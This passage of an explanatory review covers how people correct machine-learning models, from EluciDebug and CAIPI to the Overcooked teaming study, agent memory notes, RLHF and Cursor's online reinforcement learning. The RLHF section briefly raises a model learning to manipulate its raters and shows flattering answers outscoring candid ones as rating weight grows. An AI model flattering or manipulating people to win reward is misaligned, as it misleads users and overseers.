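Suppose that three quarters of the labeled messages are routine, and that a new message contains "outage" once and no other counted word. Before the correction, the odds that it is urgent are 1.67 × 1/3, or 0.56 to 1, so the program files it under "routine" with 64% confidence. After the correction, the odds are 1.56 to 1, and the program moves the message to "urgent" with 61% confidence. To reach the same ratio with labels alone, the user would have to file about 17 more urgent messages, if each contained "outage" once among five counted words. Those messages would also strengthen any other words they contained.

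Later labels could dilute the correction. If all the counts doubled while *p* stayed at 11, the ratio would fall from 4.69 to 3.65. EluciDebug therefore raises the smoothing terms in proportion to the counts, which keeps the ratio at 4.69. A mistaken correction doesn't fade either, so users need to notice and undo it.

### What users achieved with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version, and 37 used one that had no explanations and accepted only labels. Each person had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible at telling hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with five labeled messages on each sport, and participants had another 1,185 unlabeled messages available.

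The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there) with recall (the share of the topic's messages that the classifier finds).

| Average per participant | Full EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | not possible |
| Final F1, selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
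| Final F1, all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 gain per action, selected words | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 gain per action, all words | 0.97% | 0.65% |
| Score for understanding the classifier (maximum 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the classifier that participants used, each action in the full version improved the classifier about twice as much, and the final result was better. The ranking reversed when the researchers later retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labeled messages. This second analysis ignored the word corrections and used only the labels, so it compared 47 labels with 182. It shows that more labels produce a better classifier, and that people who can correct reasons may neglect labeling. Three participants with the full version labeled nothing. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of feedback where labeling is quick, but they didn't test a classifier that used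 both all the words and the word corrections.

The reported gain in understanding was 52%. Most of it came from words with no obvious link to a topic, which the classifier used because they happened to occur in its few training messages. On these, users of the full version scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. However, only the first group could consult a chart of important words during the test, so part of the gain may reflect reading the chart instead of a better mental model. Users of the full version averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size, although their version had displayed that effect for every message they selected. The others, who had not seen it, averaged 0.6.

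### Corrections for neural networks

A neural network has no word counts to edit. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn the user's correction into new training data instead. They call the approach explanatory interactive learning and their program CAIPI.

In each round, CAIPI picks a case, typically one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's answer with an explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of the case, for instance with some words removed, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. CAIPI then makes copies of the case, replaces the marked part in each with other content, such as random content, and adds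 them to the training data with the same label. Because the label stays the same whatever the marked part contains, relying on that part no longer helps the model predict the label in training.

Teso and Kersting tried these altered copies on a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing. They placed a small patch in a corner of each picture. The patch's shade corresponded to the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. The result is an upper limit on what users might achieve, since the experiment simulated a user who marked every patch and never made a mistake.

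The 17 students in the user study watched a model learn and then judged whether it had found the right rule, but they did not correct it. Without explanations, 35% thought it had found the right rule. When the same predictions came with explanations that pointed to a wrong rule, only 12% did. People can evidently use explanations to notice a wrong reason, at least in nine-pixel images.

Ross and colleagues leave the data alone and change the penalty that training minimizes. In slightly simplified notation, the new penalty is

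*L* = Σ −log(*q*) + λ₁ × Σ (*A* × *g*)² + λ₂ × Σ *w*²

The first term trains the model to give right answers. For each case, *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so −log(*q*) is near zero if the model was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong.

The second term, for right reasons, sums over every input of every case. *A* is 1 if a person has marked the input as irrelevant for that case, and 0 otherwise. The slope *g* measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. Precisely, it is the derivative, with respect to that input, of the sum of the log probabilities of all possible answers. Only marked inputs add to the term, each in proportion to the square of *g*, so strong dependence on a marked input is penalized especially heavily.

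The third term penalizes large parameters *w*, which is standard practice. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

In the ward program, the nurse's correction would set the heart rate entry in *A* to 1 for every patient on a beta blocker. Suppose the model gave such a patient an 8% risk and the patient deteriorated. The first term is then −log(0.08), or about 2.5. If the slope for heart rate is 0.04 and λ₁ is 1,000, the second term adds 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6. Training can reduce the second term only by making the score less sensitive to heart rate in those patients. For everyone else *A* is 0, so a model that is flexible enough can keep using heart rate for them.

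Developers normally set constants such as λ₁ to whichever value gives the best accuracy on held-out cases. Ross and colleagues warn against this here, because the held-out cases often contain the same misleading pattern, and a model that exploits it will score higher on them. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size, as in the example.

Their main test was similar to the one with clothing, but used handwritten digits. An ordinary network scored 96% on normal test images. Its test score fell to 55% when a gray patch revealed the digit in training but not in the test. Penalizing reliance on the patches brought the score back to normal. A simpler experiment with colored squares suggests people wouldn't have to mark every case. Marking 50 examples, about 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the model to a different rule, provided every training step included some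 of them.

The penalty can only remove a wrong reason. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant in the pneumonia model, the model would stop treating it as protective but would still not learn that asthma raises the risk, because nothing in the records shows this.

### Correcting named concepts

Marking pixels works for a patch in the corner of an image, but most reasons are harder to mark this way. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers of computer vision models, who described possible faults in terms of things and attributes. In the study's example, a model recognized a species of woodpecker by the cactus it was sitting on. "Ignore the cactus" is a natural correction, but it is hard to express by marking pixels because no single pixel stands for a cactus.

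Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, build such terms into the model. One part of the network takes an image and estimates a list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "barred back" and "red cap". A second part predicts the species from this list alone. The designers need training images labeled with both the concepts and the species.

Suppose the second part computes 2 × barred back + 3 × red cap − 2.5 and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. For one photograph, the first part gives the barred back 0.9 but the red cap only 0.2, because the cap is in shadow. The result is −0.1, which means a 48% chance that the bird is a Gila woodpecker. A birdwatcher who can make out the cap sets its value to 1, which raises the result to 2.3 and the probability to 91%.

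This corrects the photograph's classification but doesn't change the model. The model is retrained only if the developers add the corrected value to the first part's training data, or if someone changes the weights in the second part. Changing those weights is about as direct as editing a small decision tree. Users also can't correct a reason that isn't named on the list. And if training allows the concept scores to carry extra information, the score for "red cap" may partly reflect the cactus, which would make the explanation unsound.

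### Which explanations help experts improve a model?

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) studied real experts correcting a model's training data. The 70 participants, who were healthcare workers and trainees, used a model that predicted diabetes from eight measurements. It was trained on the records of 768 women, which had visible faults such as many implausible zeros and some extreme values. Participants could leave out a measurement, restrict its range, or choose automatic repairs from a menu. The system then retrained the model and updated the explanations.

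Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The data dashboard described the training records, including the distribution of each measurement and an overall quality score. The model dashboard showed which measurements most affected the predictions, along with approximate decision rules. The combined dashboard showed the contents of both.

With the combined dashboard, 88.8% of participants raised the model's accuracy within 15 minutes, and this group's models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group. The group also reported a heavier workload. The paper gives success rates of 59.25% for the data dashboard and 40% for the model dashboard, but these percentages fit the group sizes only if the two groups are swapped, so the paper contains an error. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups. The choice of dashboard did not significantly affect participants'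 trust or understanding.

Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why a ranking of measurements was not enough. Sixteen of them found explanations of the model alone insufficient or hard to act on. They already had views on which measurements matter in diabetes, and a ranking gave them nothing to fix. A nurse could see an error to fix in a column full of zeros, though, because a living patient can't have a blood pressure of zero.

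In all three groups, manual changes succeeded more often than automatic repairs. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) tested this directly in a follow-up, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, by assigning 74 healthcare workers and trainees to one method or the other. Manual control took more clicks, but 84% of that group improved the model, compared with 67% of the automatic group.

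These success rates are probably too optimistic. In EXMOS, the dashboard showed the model's accuracy on the test records. Participants could try as many changes as they liked, and the researchers asked them to keep whichever gave the highest score. If a user makes five changes that have no real effect, and each has a one-in-three chance of raising the score by luck, the probability that at least one raises it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Luck doesn't easily explain why the combined dashboard did best, since every group could retry, but measuring how much the models really improved would require testing them on new patients.

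### How corrections go wrong

Users can overfit a model, or fit it to chance patterns in the data that won't recur, through repeated attempts. They can also do so in a single round if they repeat back what the system has just shown them. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, measured this second effect with a model that learned from only 500 reviews of kitchen products to predict star ratings from the words in the reviews. Participants used sliders to say how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

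For the phrase "buy this", the model's estimate was 70%, and people who saw that estimate answered 77% on average. A system that treats their answer as independent evidence multiplies odds of 2.33 to 1 (for 70%) by 3.35 to 1 (for 77%) and arrives at 89%. This counts the training data twice, once directly and once through the user.

Daee and colleagues correct for this by assuming that users combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge by the rules of probability, and then working backwards. Dividing the odds from the user's answer (3.35) by the displayed odds (2.33) gives odds of 1.43 to 1, or 59%, as the user's own contribution. The system then updates the model with this smaller number.

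The average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without any feedback. Feedback from people who saw the model's estimates lowered it to 1.744. The remedy lowered it further to 1.705 and improved the result for all 22 participants, which suggests that double counting had wasted a good part of the users' knowledge. The remedy may work less well for users who leave a slider where they find it, because it assumes that users weigh the evidence rationally.

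A wrong explanation can also lead a user to correct the wrong thing. Ross and colleagues built a data set that mixed measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumors. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it clearly relied on them. Yet the only important input LIME identified was a tumor measurement. A user who trusted that explanation would have seen no reason to correct the model's use of the flower measurements. The slopes that Ross and colleagues use did reveal this reliance. However, the slopes are exact only for small changes to an input, and they can be close to zero when the model is very confident about a case.

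Even a good explanation can mislead a user who already suspects a particular fault. Balayn and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a set of explanation tools and asked them to find the faults in an image classifier. Two thirds succeeded, but some misread the explanations as confirming what they already suspected and identified the wrong fault.

Sometimes a model can't fully incorporate a correction. In one of Teso and Kersting's simulations, the right rule depended on only a few pixels. Corrections barely changed a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many inputs, but they worked on one that favors a few inputs.

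These risks make it unwise to let one person's correction take effect for everyone without a check. In the EXMOS interviews, six of the ten nurses who had used the model dashboard worried that a wrong change could harm predictions, and participants proposed that a group of nurses and doctors review changes before accepting them.

### Correcting a language model's reasoning

A language model's reasons appear in ordinary sentences, so users can correct them without charts or sliders. Users first have to find the faulty step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports an experiment in which 125 participants performed significantly better when they could work through a model's mathematical reasoning in an interactive display. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) breaks the reasoning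 into self-contained steps that users can check and correct one by one. Participants found this format more useful and easier to use, though this is weaker evidence than finding more errors would be.

The next step is to say what is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares user replies that supply the right fact, only point to the problem, or only say the answer is wrong. More specific feedback led to better corrections, as one would expect from the case of Alice's email.

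Users can also change the reasoning directly. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) displays it as a hierarchy of topics in which the user can delete or add considerations. The study's 16 participants could quickly find and interrupt faulty reasoning. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user rewrite the faulty step and keep the sound ones, then condenses the edited version into a new prompt. On science and mathematics problems, this reportedly improved the rate of successful corrections by over 25%, with about 40% less text for the model to process.

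Editing a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so the same error can return. To make a correction last, developers have to train on it. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) does this for proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers trained a model to repair failed proofs and explain what had gone wrong. When they gave its explanations to a second model, that model repaired 29% of the proofs, compared with 4% when the explanations came from the untrained version. Good explanations of errors evidently help a lot, although here a model wrote them rather than a user. Training the model to explain errors also made it less successful at repairing proofs. It repaired 27.4% on the first try, compared with 31.2% for a version trained only to repair them.

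All of this assumes that a model's stated reasoning at least partly reflects how it gets its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Someone who corrects such an explanation may be just as overconfident about what the correction will change. Training on a model's stated reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative, and OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it doesn't show its models' reasoning to its automated graders.

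## Does a team improve when the machine can be changed between rounds?

When a person and an AI act together, a more accurate model doesn't always make a better team, because the AI can act more sensibly by itself and still get in the person's way. Researchers usually judge a correction by the model's accuracy, but Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the team's score in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. Fifty people played a cooking game with an AI partner, four rounds in each of two kitchens, and some could rewrite the partner's rules after each round.

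### The cooking game

The game, Overcooked-AI, is a common test of cooperation between people and programs. Two cooks have 200 time steps to serve as many soups as they can. They collect ingredients, cook them in a pot, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it. Both receive the same points. Paleja and colleagues made the two cooks move simultaneously, because otherwise a program could score highly without cooperating, just by moving faster than any person.

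In the first kitchen, Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass items to each other. In the second, Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone. Serving a soup made of onions and tomatoes there earns 50 points, and serving a soup with one ingredient earns 30. Passing ingredients across the central counter makes mixed soups possible but takes time. Counting only serving points, the pair scores higher with mixed soups as long as passing reduces the number of soups they serve by less than 40%.

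The researchers wrote two strategies by hand to measure how much cooperation could raise the score in the second kitchen. Pairs of programs that worked separately scored 306, and pairs that shared ingredients scored 408.

Trained partners often fail to learn the shared plan. When a person playing with a publicly available AI in another kitchen put an onion on the counter for it to take, the AI froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the pair scored 0. When the person adopted the AI's habit of working separately, the pair scored 40. This is only a demonstration, but it explains why a player might want to change the partner.

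### Training a partner that people can read

The editable partner was a decision tree that chose actions using 13 yes-or-no facts about what each cook was holding, the state of the pots, and the objects on the counters. Each action was a whole task, such as "get an onion", and a separate planner computed the steps. Using yes-or-no facts and whole tasks helped keep the tree small.

The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. This works best when a small change in a parameter produces a small change in behavior. In an ordinary tree, a threshold can move without any effect until an answer suddenly flips. The researchers therefore gave each question a soft version:

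*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*w* · *x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is the list of facts, *w* their weights, *b* the threshold, and *α* sets how sharp the decision is. *y* is the degree to which the answer is yes. Suppose a question depends only on whether a pot is full, with a weight of 1, a threshold of 0.5 and an *α* of 5. Then *y* is 0.92 for a full pot and 0.08 for any other. During play, the program reduces each question to a single fact and turns *y* into a plain yes or no. It uses the soft version only to work out which way to adjust the parameters.

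The answers lead to a leaf, which holds a probability for each errand. Training penalizes leaves that spread the probability over many errands, because the partner is more predictable when most of it falls on a few.

Large trees learned better than small ones, so the researchers started with 256 leaves and pruned the tree afterwards. The pruning program removes branches that no situation can reach. If one question has already established that the pot is full, the "not full" branch of a later question about the same thing can be removed without changing how the partner plays. The final trees had two leaves for the first kitchen and three for the second, so the partner's entire strategy in the first kitchen consisted of one question.

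People who could edit the tree could add or remove questions, change which fact a question checked, and change the errands and their probabilities. They could build a tree up to four questions deep, with at most 16 leaves, and had no time limit. A player who wanted mixed soups might add a question about whether an onion was on the counter and, if it was, send the partner for a tomato. Letting players edit the tree applies explanatory debugging to a teammate.

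### Five kinds of partner

The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each kind of partner:

| Partner | What happened between rounds | What the person saw |
|---|---|---|
| Edited tree | The person changed the tree | The tree |
| Self-tuning tree | The program retrained itself on recent play | The updated tree |
| Visible fixed tree | Nothing changed | The tree |
| Hidden fixed tree | Nothing changed | Neither tree nor explanation |
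| Fixed neural network | Nothing changed | No explanation |

The first four partners started with the same tree in each kitchen. After each round, the self-tuning program trained an imitation of the person on their recent play, then practiced with the imitation for five minutes. It kept the new tree only if simulated games showed an improvement.

The researchers trained the neural network with a method called fictitious co-play. For each kitchen, they first trained 32 practice partners and saved each at three skill levels, which gave 96 partners. They then trained the network to play well with all of them.

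The network was a much stronger player from the start. In simulated games with the partners they had trained with, the two models averaged:

| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

In the second kitchen, even the network scored less than the 306 points the hand-written programs had earned by working separately. Paleja and colleagues suspect that its practice partners caused this. About a third of those partners acted at random, so the network may have learned to do the work by itself.

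### What happened over four rounds

The researchers told participants to aim for the highest score in the last round. The statistical tests gave these results:

| | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | The network beat the edited tree and both fixed trees (*p* < 0.01 each) | The network beat the self-tuning tree and both fixed trees (*p* < 0.01 each), and the edited tree beat the visible fixed tree |
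| Improvement from round 1 to round 4 | None was significant | The edited and self-tuning trees improved (*p* < 0.01 each) |

In the last round of Forced Coordination, the network's lead over the self-tuning tree narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers compared each person's best round instead, the network beat all four trees there.

The best evidence that changing the partner helps comes from Optional Collaboration, where the group that could edit the partner's tree did better than the group that could only read it. Both groups started with the same partner. The editors also had as long as they liked to think about strategy, so some of the gain may come from the extra thought.

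The improvement over rounds was fairly consistent too. With ten people, the researchers' test can give *p* < 0.01 only if at most two of them did worse in the last round than in the first.

The evidence for the self-tuning tree is weaker. It improved on its first-round result, but the paper reports no significant lead over either fixed tree in the last round. Players also found it less fluent to work with than the edited tree (*p* < 0.01). Five minutes of practice with an imitation built from a few rounds of play was probably too little, and the researchers note that this training was not guaranteed to help.

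Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit by itself. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes effective teaming as a causal chain from explanation to mutual adaptation to shared mental models. The cooking study suggests that an explanation may do little for a team's score unless someone can act on it. However, the study can't rule out a benefit, because with two groups of ten, a standard *t*-test would detect a true difference of one standard deviation only about 56% of the time. The trees were also so short that players may have worked out the rules by watching.

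No team improved significantly in Forced Coordination. With the edited tree, the average score dropped after the first round and later rose, and several people did better in rounds three and four than anyone playing with the network. Paleja and colleagues compare this pattern to Tuckman's model of group development, in which a team goes through a period of conflict before it settles on ways of working. They think more rounds might have shown a lasting rise. Early edits may also have broken a working strategy, because neither cook in this kitchen can finish a soup alone and one bad rule holds up both.

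Some people found editing much harder than others. The interface's usability score averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Scores ranged from below 35, which the researchers regard as poor, to above 75, which they regard as good. In Optional Collaboration, people familiar with decision trees improved more. The participants were aged 18 to 32, all had some college education, and most were in engineering, so a more typical workforce might find the tree harder to edit.

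The network's overall win is weak evidence on whether a partner should be interpretable, because the tree was a weaker player even before anyone edited it. In Optional Collaboration, the network's lead over the edited tree was no longer significant, and players' ratings of the two did not differ significantly in either kitchen. Both partners that improved were changeable and interpretable, and the study had no neural network that changed between rounds, so it can't show whether a changeable partner also has to be interpretable.

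All the teams with a human member fell well short of the 408 points that the cooperative programs had scored. The paper calls this a critical negative result for learning-based methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the two cooperative programs followed the same plan from the first step and made no human mistakes. Nobody tested a person with the hand-written partner, and that person might also have left the partner's onions on the counter. The simulated games are a better comparison because they involved no people. In those games the network scored 295 and the tree 171, so training had failed to find a cooperative strategy that the researchers could write by hand.

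A better starting partner might therefore give players some of what they tried to get by editing. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes partners for the same game that organize their work into subtasks that people also use. Players, who did not have to edit anything, rated these partners as significantly more fluent and more trusted than a fictitious co-play partner, and as more helpful in adapting to the task.

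### Explanations while the work is going on

Players of the cooking game read the tree between rounds, when nothing else needed their attention. In two earlier experiments, the same group showed people explanations while they worked. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021), the task was to build a house of 89 pieces in the video game Minecraft. A robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The two shared supplies through a chest and couldn't talk. The person could always see what the robot saw.

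The robot followed two small decision trees that the researchers had written by hand. It used one to infer what the person was doing and the other to choose its next action based on that inference. The screen showed either no explanation, a short status phrase giving the trees' current outputs, or the trees themselves with the active path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recordings of play under all three conditions. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions about three levels of situational awareness:

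| Level | What the questions tested | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is happening now | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | How the robot makes its decisions | Better with the status phrase (*p* < 0.05) and with the trees (*p* < 0.001) |
| Projection | What the robot will do next | Better with the trees (*p* < 0.05) |

The trees were evidently the most informative display. The second experiment tested whether this information made people faster when they had to build the house themselves. Its 30 participants had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once under each condition. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, although only the explanation changed.

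The researchers divided participants into 13 novices and 17 experts, based on two clusters in their times for building alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the full trees than with no explanation, and they were slower with the trees than with the phrase. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. Experts who saw both of the robot's trees were also slower than those who saw only the tree that chose its actions.

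Paleja and colleagues think the experts could already predict the robot fairly well, because the researchers had tuned it to be cooperative, so reading the explanation took time and told them little they could use. The groups are small, and the researchers formed them only after looking at the building times, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Participants as a whole rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. Designers who relied on these ratings would have chosen a display that slowed down the most skilled users.

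This supports giving detailed explanations between rounds and only a brief status during them, at least for fast work. A hospital could let staff examine a program's rules at a weekly review and show them a one-line status on the ward. Neither set of experiments directly compared explaining between rounds with explaining during them.

### Learning in both directions

In the cooking study, the researchers tracked the team's score and asked players to rate their partners, but did not test whether the players became better cooks. In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, Dov Te'eni and colleagues explicitly aim for a system in which people keep learning from what the machine finds, while continual human involvement limits the machine's bias and loss of performance.

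When an analyst and a classifier disagree about whether a message contains a threat, an ordinary correction would teach only the model. In reciprocal learning, the analyst also learns from the disagreement. The classifier may have learned a new slang term that the analyst didn't know, or the analyst may recognize a joke that the classifier labeled a threat. The system has to show enough of its reasons for either of them to learn from the other.

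*Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, by Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav, bases its approach on theories of how two people learn together and on Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying in pairs. The group has also built a text classification system and tried it in two cybersecurity case studies. The comparison with human study partners is limited because people and machines learn so differently; for example, a classifier can train on thousands of examples overnight, while a person may remember one striking case for years.

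This goal changes how a team should divide its work. *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* argues that teams can no longer assign tasks based on performance alone. It proposes assigning them dynamically, starting from a decision about how much autonomy the machine should have.

Learning to defer may give the best results today, but whoever isn't assigned a case gets no practice from it. Suppose the classifier classifies 95% of routine messages correctly and the analyst 90%. Sending 100 of these messages to the analyst would lead to about five more errors, but the analyst would stay in practice and the developers would get 100 new human judgments to compare with the model's. Whether that is worth five errors depends on how serious they are and how soon the team will need the analyst's skill. If the team has time, it could avoid most of these errors by having both classify the messages and checking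 the ones where they disagree.

The experiments on game partners would be judged differently by this standard, because a partner that compensates perfectly for one person's habits may raise the team's score while the person learns nothing. To detect this, researchers would have to test the person alone before and after the experiment, or with an unfamiliar partner.

### Changing an agent by instruction and memory

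Because many players struggled with the editor, Paleja and colleagues suggest that changing a partner may be easier in plain language than by editing a tree. Users can change language-model agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, in this way. They can write standing instructions, correct the agent's work, or have it save a note for later, such as "ask me before ordering supplies".

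Like an edited prompt, none of this retrains the model. A saved note affects the output only when the program adds it to the current task. From the user's side, a note and retraining may look alike, because in both cases the agent behaves differently the next day. But they last and fail in different ways, and editing a tree differs from both:

| | Editing a tree | Saving a note | Changing a model's parameters |
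|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Whenever play reaches the edited part | When the program includes the note and the model follows it | Whenever the model runs, though not always as intended |
| What else it may change | Only cases that reach the edited part | Other tasks for which the program includes the note | Cases that seem unrelated |
| How to undo it | Reverse the edit | Delete the note | Restore the old version or train again |
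| When a new model arrives | Someone must repeat the edit | The note can carry over, but the new model may interpret it differently | Developers must train the change into the new model |

A note is easy to write and delete, but less dependable than an edit to a tree. Suppose the program includes the right note in 90% of the cases where it matters, and the model follows it in 90% of those. The note then works 81% of the time. If a task depends on three such notes and they fail independently, all three work only 53% of the time. Users may also forget old notes, which can conflict with newer ones.

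Notes at least let a team adapt an agent to its own work. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, designers usually configure agents before the team starts. Research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human values and instructions, has mostly dealt with people in general. The review argues that agents should learn a particular team's mission and values by interacting with its members.

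*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise says that successful collaboration depends largely on the AI's ability to adapt through feedback, demonstrations and joint work. It also says the agent needs a model of the goals, the other members' intentions, and how the environment works. The self-tuning cook's imitation of the player was a crude form of such a model. A list of notes may record what a person asked for last time without giving the agent one.

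The limitation matters most in situations that the notes don't cover. *Toward Collaborative AI* (Rathnayake, 2026) reviews agents in six fields, including software engineering, healthcare and finance. These agents often carry out tasks competently but struggle to judge when to act, pause, change strategy or involve a person. The note about supplies, for example, requires the agent to ask before placing an order but doesn't cover canceling one.

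Notes can last for years if the program keeps them, but it is harder to tell whether a team that uses them still performs better after a month, on new tasks and perhaps with a new model. Researchers could bring the same people back and randomly remove the saved notes for half of them. The difference between the halves would show what the notes still contribute. Any improvement in the half without notes would reflect what the people had learned, including how to give better instructions. The cooking study does not show whether gains from edited trees last either, because each participant's whole session, including both kitchens and all the questionnaires, took about 71 minutes on average.

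## How do designers turn feedback into the next model?

A player who edits a cooking partner's decision tree changes only their own partner. The developers of a widely used model have to turn feedback from thousands or millions of people, who often disagree, into a single update that everyone receives. Most of that feedback is indirect, such as a button click or an ignored suggestion, and it is rarely as clear as an edited rule.

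### What the signals mean

| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected label | A doctor changes "stable" to "deteriorating" in a patient's record | Doctors correct only the errors they notice |
| Override | A nurse dismisses an alarm | The nurse may be wrong, or too busy to respond |
| Rating | A user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up | People may like an answer because it agrees with them |
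| Accepted suggestion | A programmer presses a key to insert suggested code | The programmer may delete the code a minute later |

Developers must also decide how to turn each event into a number. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from programmers' responses to suggested code. If the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds, the system records an acceptance. Otherwise it records a rejection, even if the programmer was still reading.

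The simplest way to use feedback is to build a new dataset of good outputs and train the model to reproduce them, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, chat models often insert code in the wrong place or repeat the code just before the cursor, so GitHub fine-tunes its completion model to fill gaps in a program. Supervised fine-tuning works when somebody can supply the right output. Many requests to a chatbot have no single right output, but people can still say which of two answers they prefer.

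### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such preferences into training in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward.
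3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, developers usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The penalty is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses them.

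The third step usually includes a charge for moving too far from the starting model. If *q* is the probability that the new model gives to an answer, and *q*₀ the probability that the starting model gave to it, the training program maximizes the average of

*r* − *β* × log(*q* / *q*₀)

With *β* at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × log(20), or about 0.3 points of reward. Without this penalty, training can drift toward odd answers that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing like them. The penalty doesn't help much when the people who made the choices were wrong or, worse, when the model learns to manipulate them.

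Companies generally combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them, including whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The weights matter as much as the rewards. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.78. If the weight rises to 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00.

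### Training on acceptances at Cursor

The code editor Cursor uses a more direct signal. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its predictions, without a reward model in between. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data for training.

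In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

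This kind of training needs responses to the current version of the model, because the right adjustment depends on what that version tends to suggest. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again, repeating this cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

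If the 28% increase in the acceptance rate is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, because the new model made 21% fewer of them (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same work, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures don't show that the model became better at predicting what they want to write.

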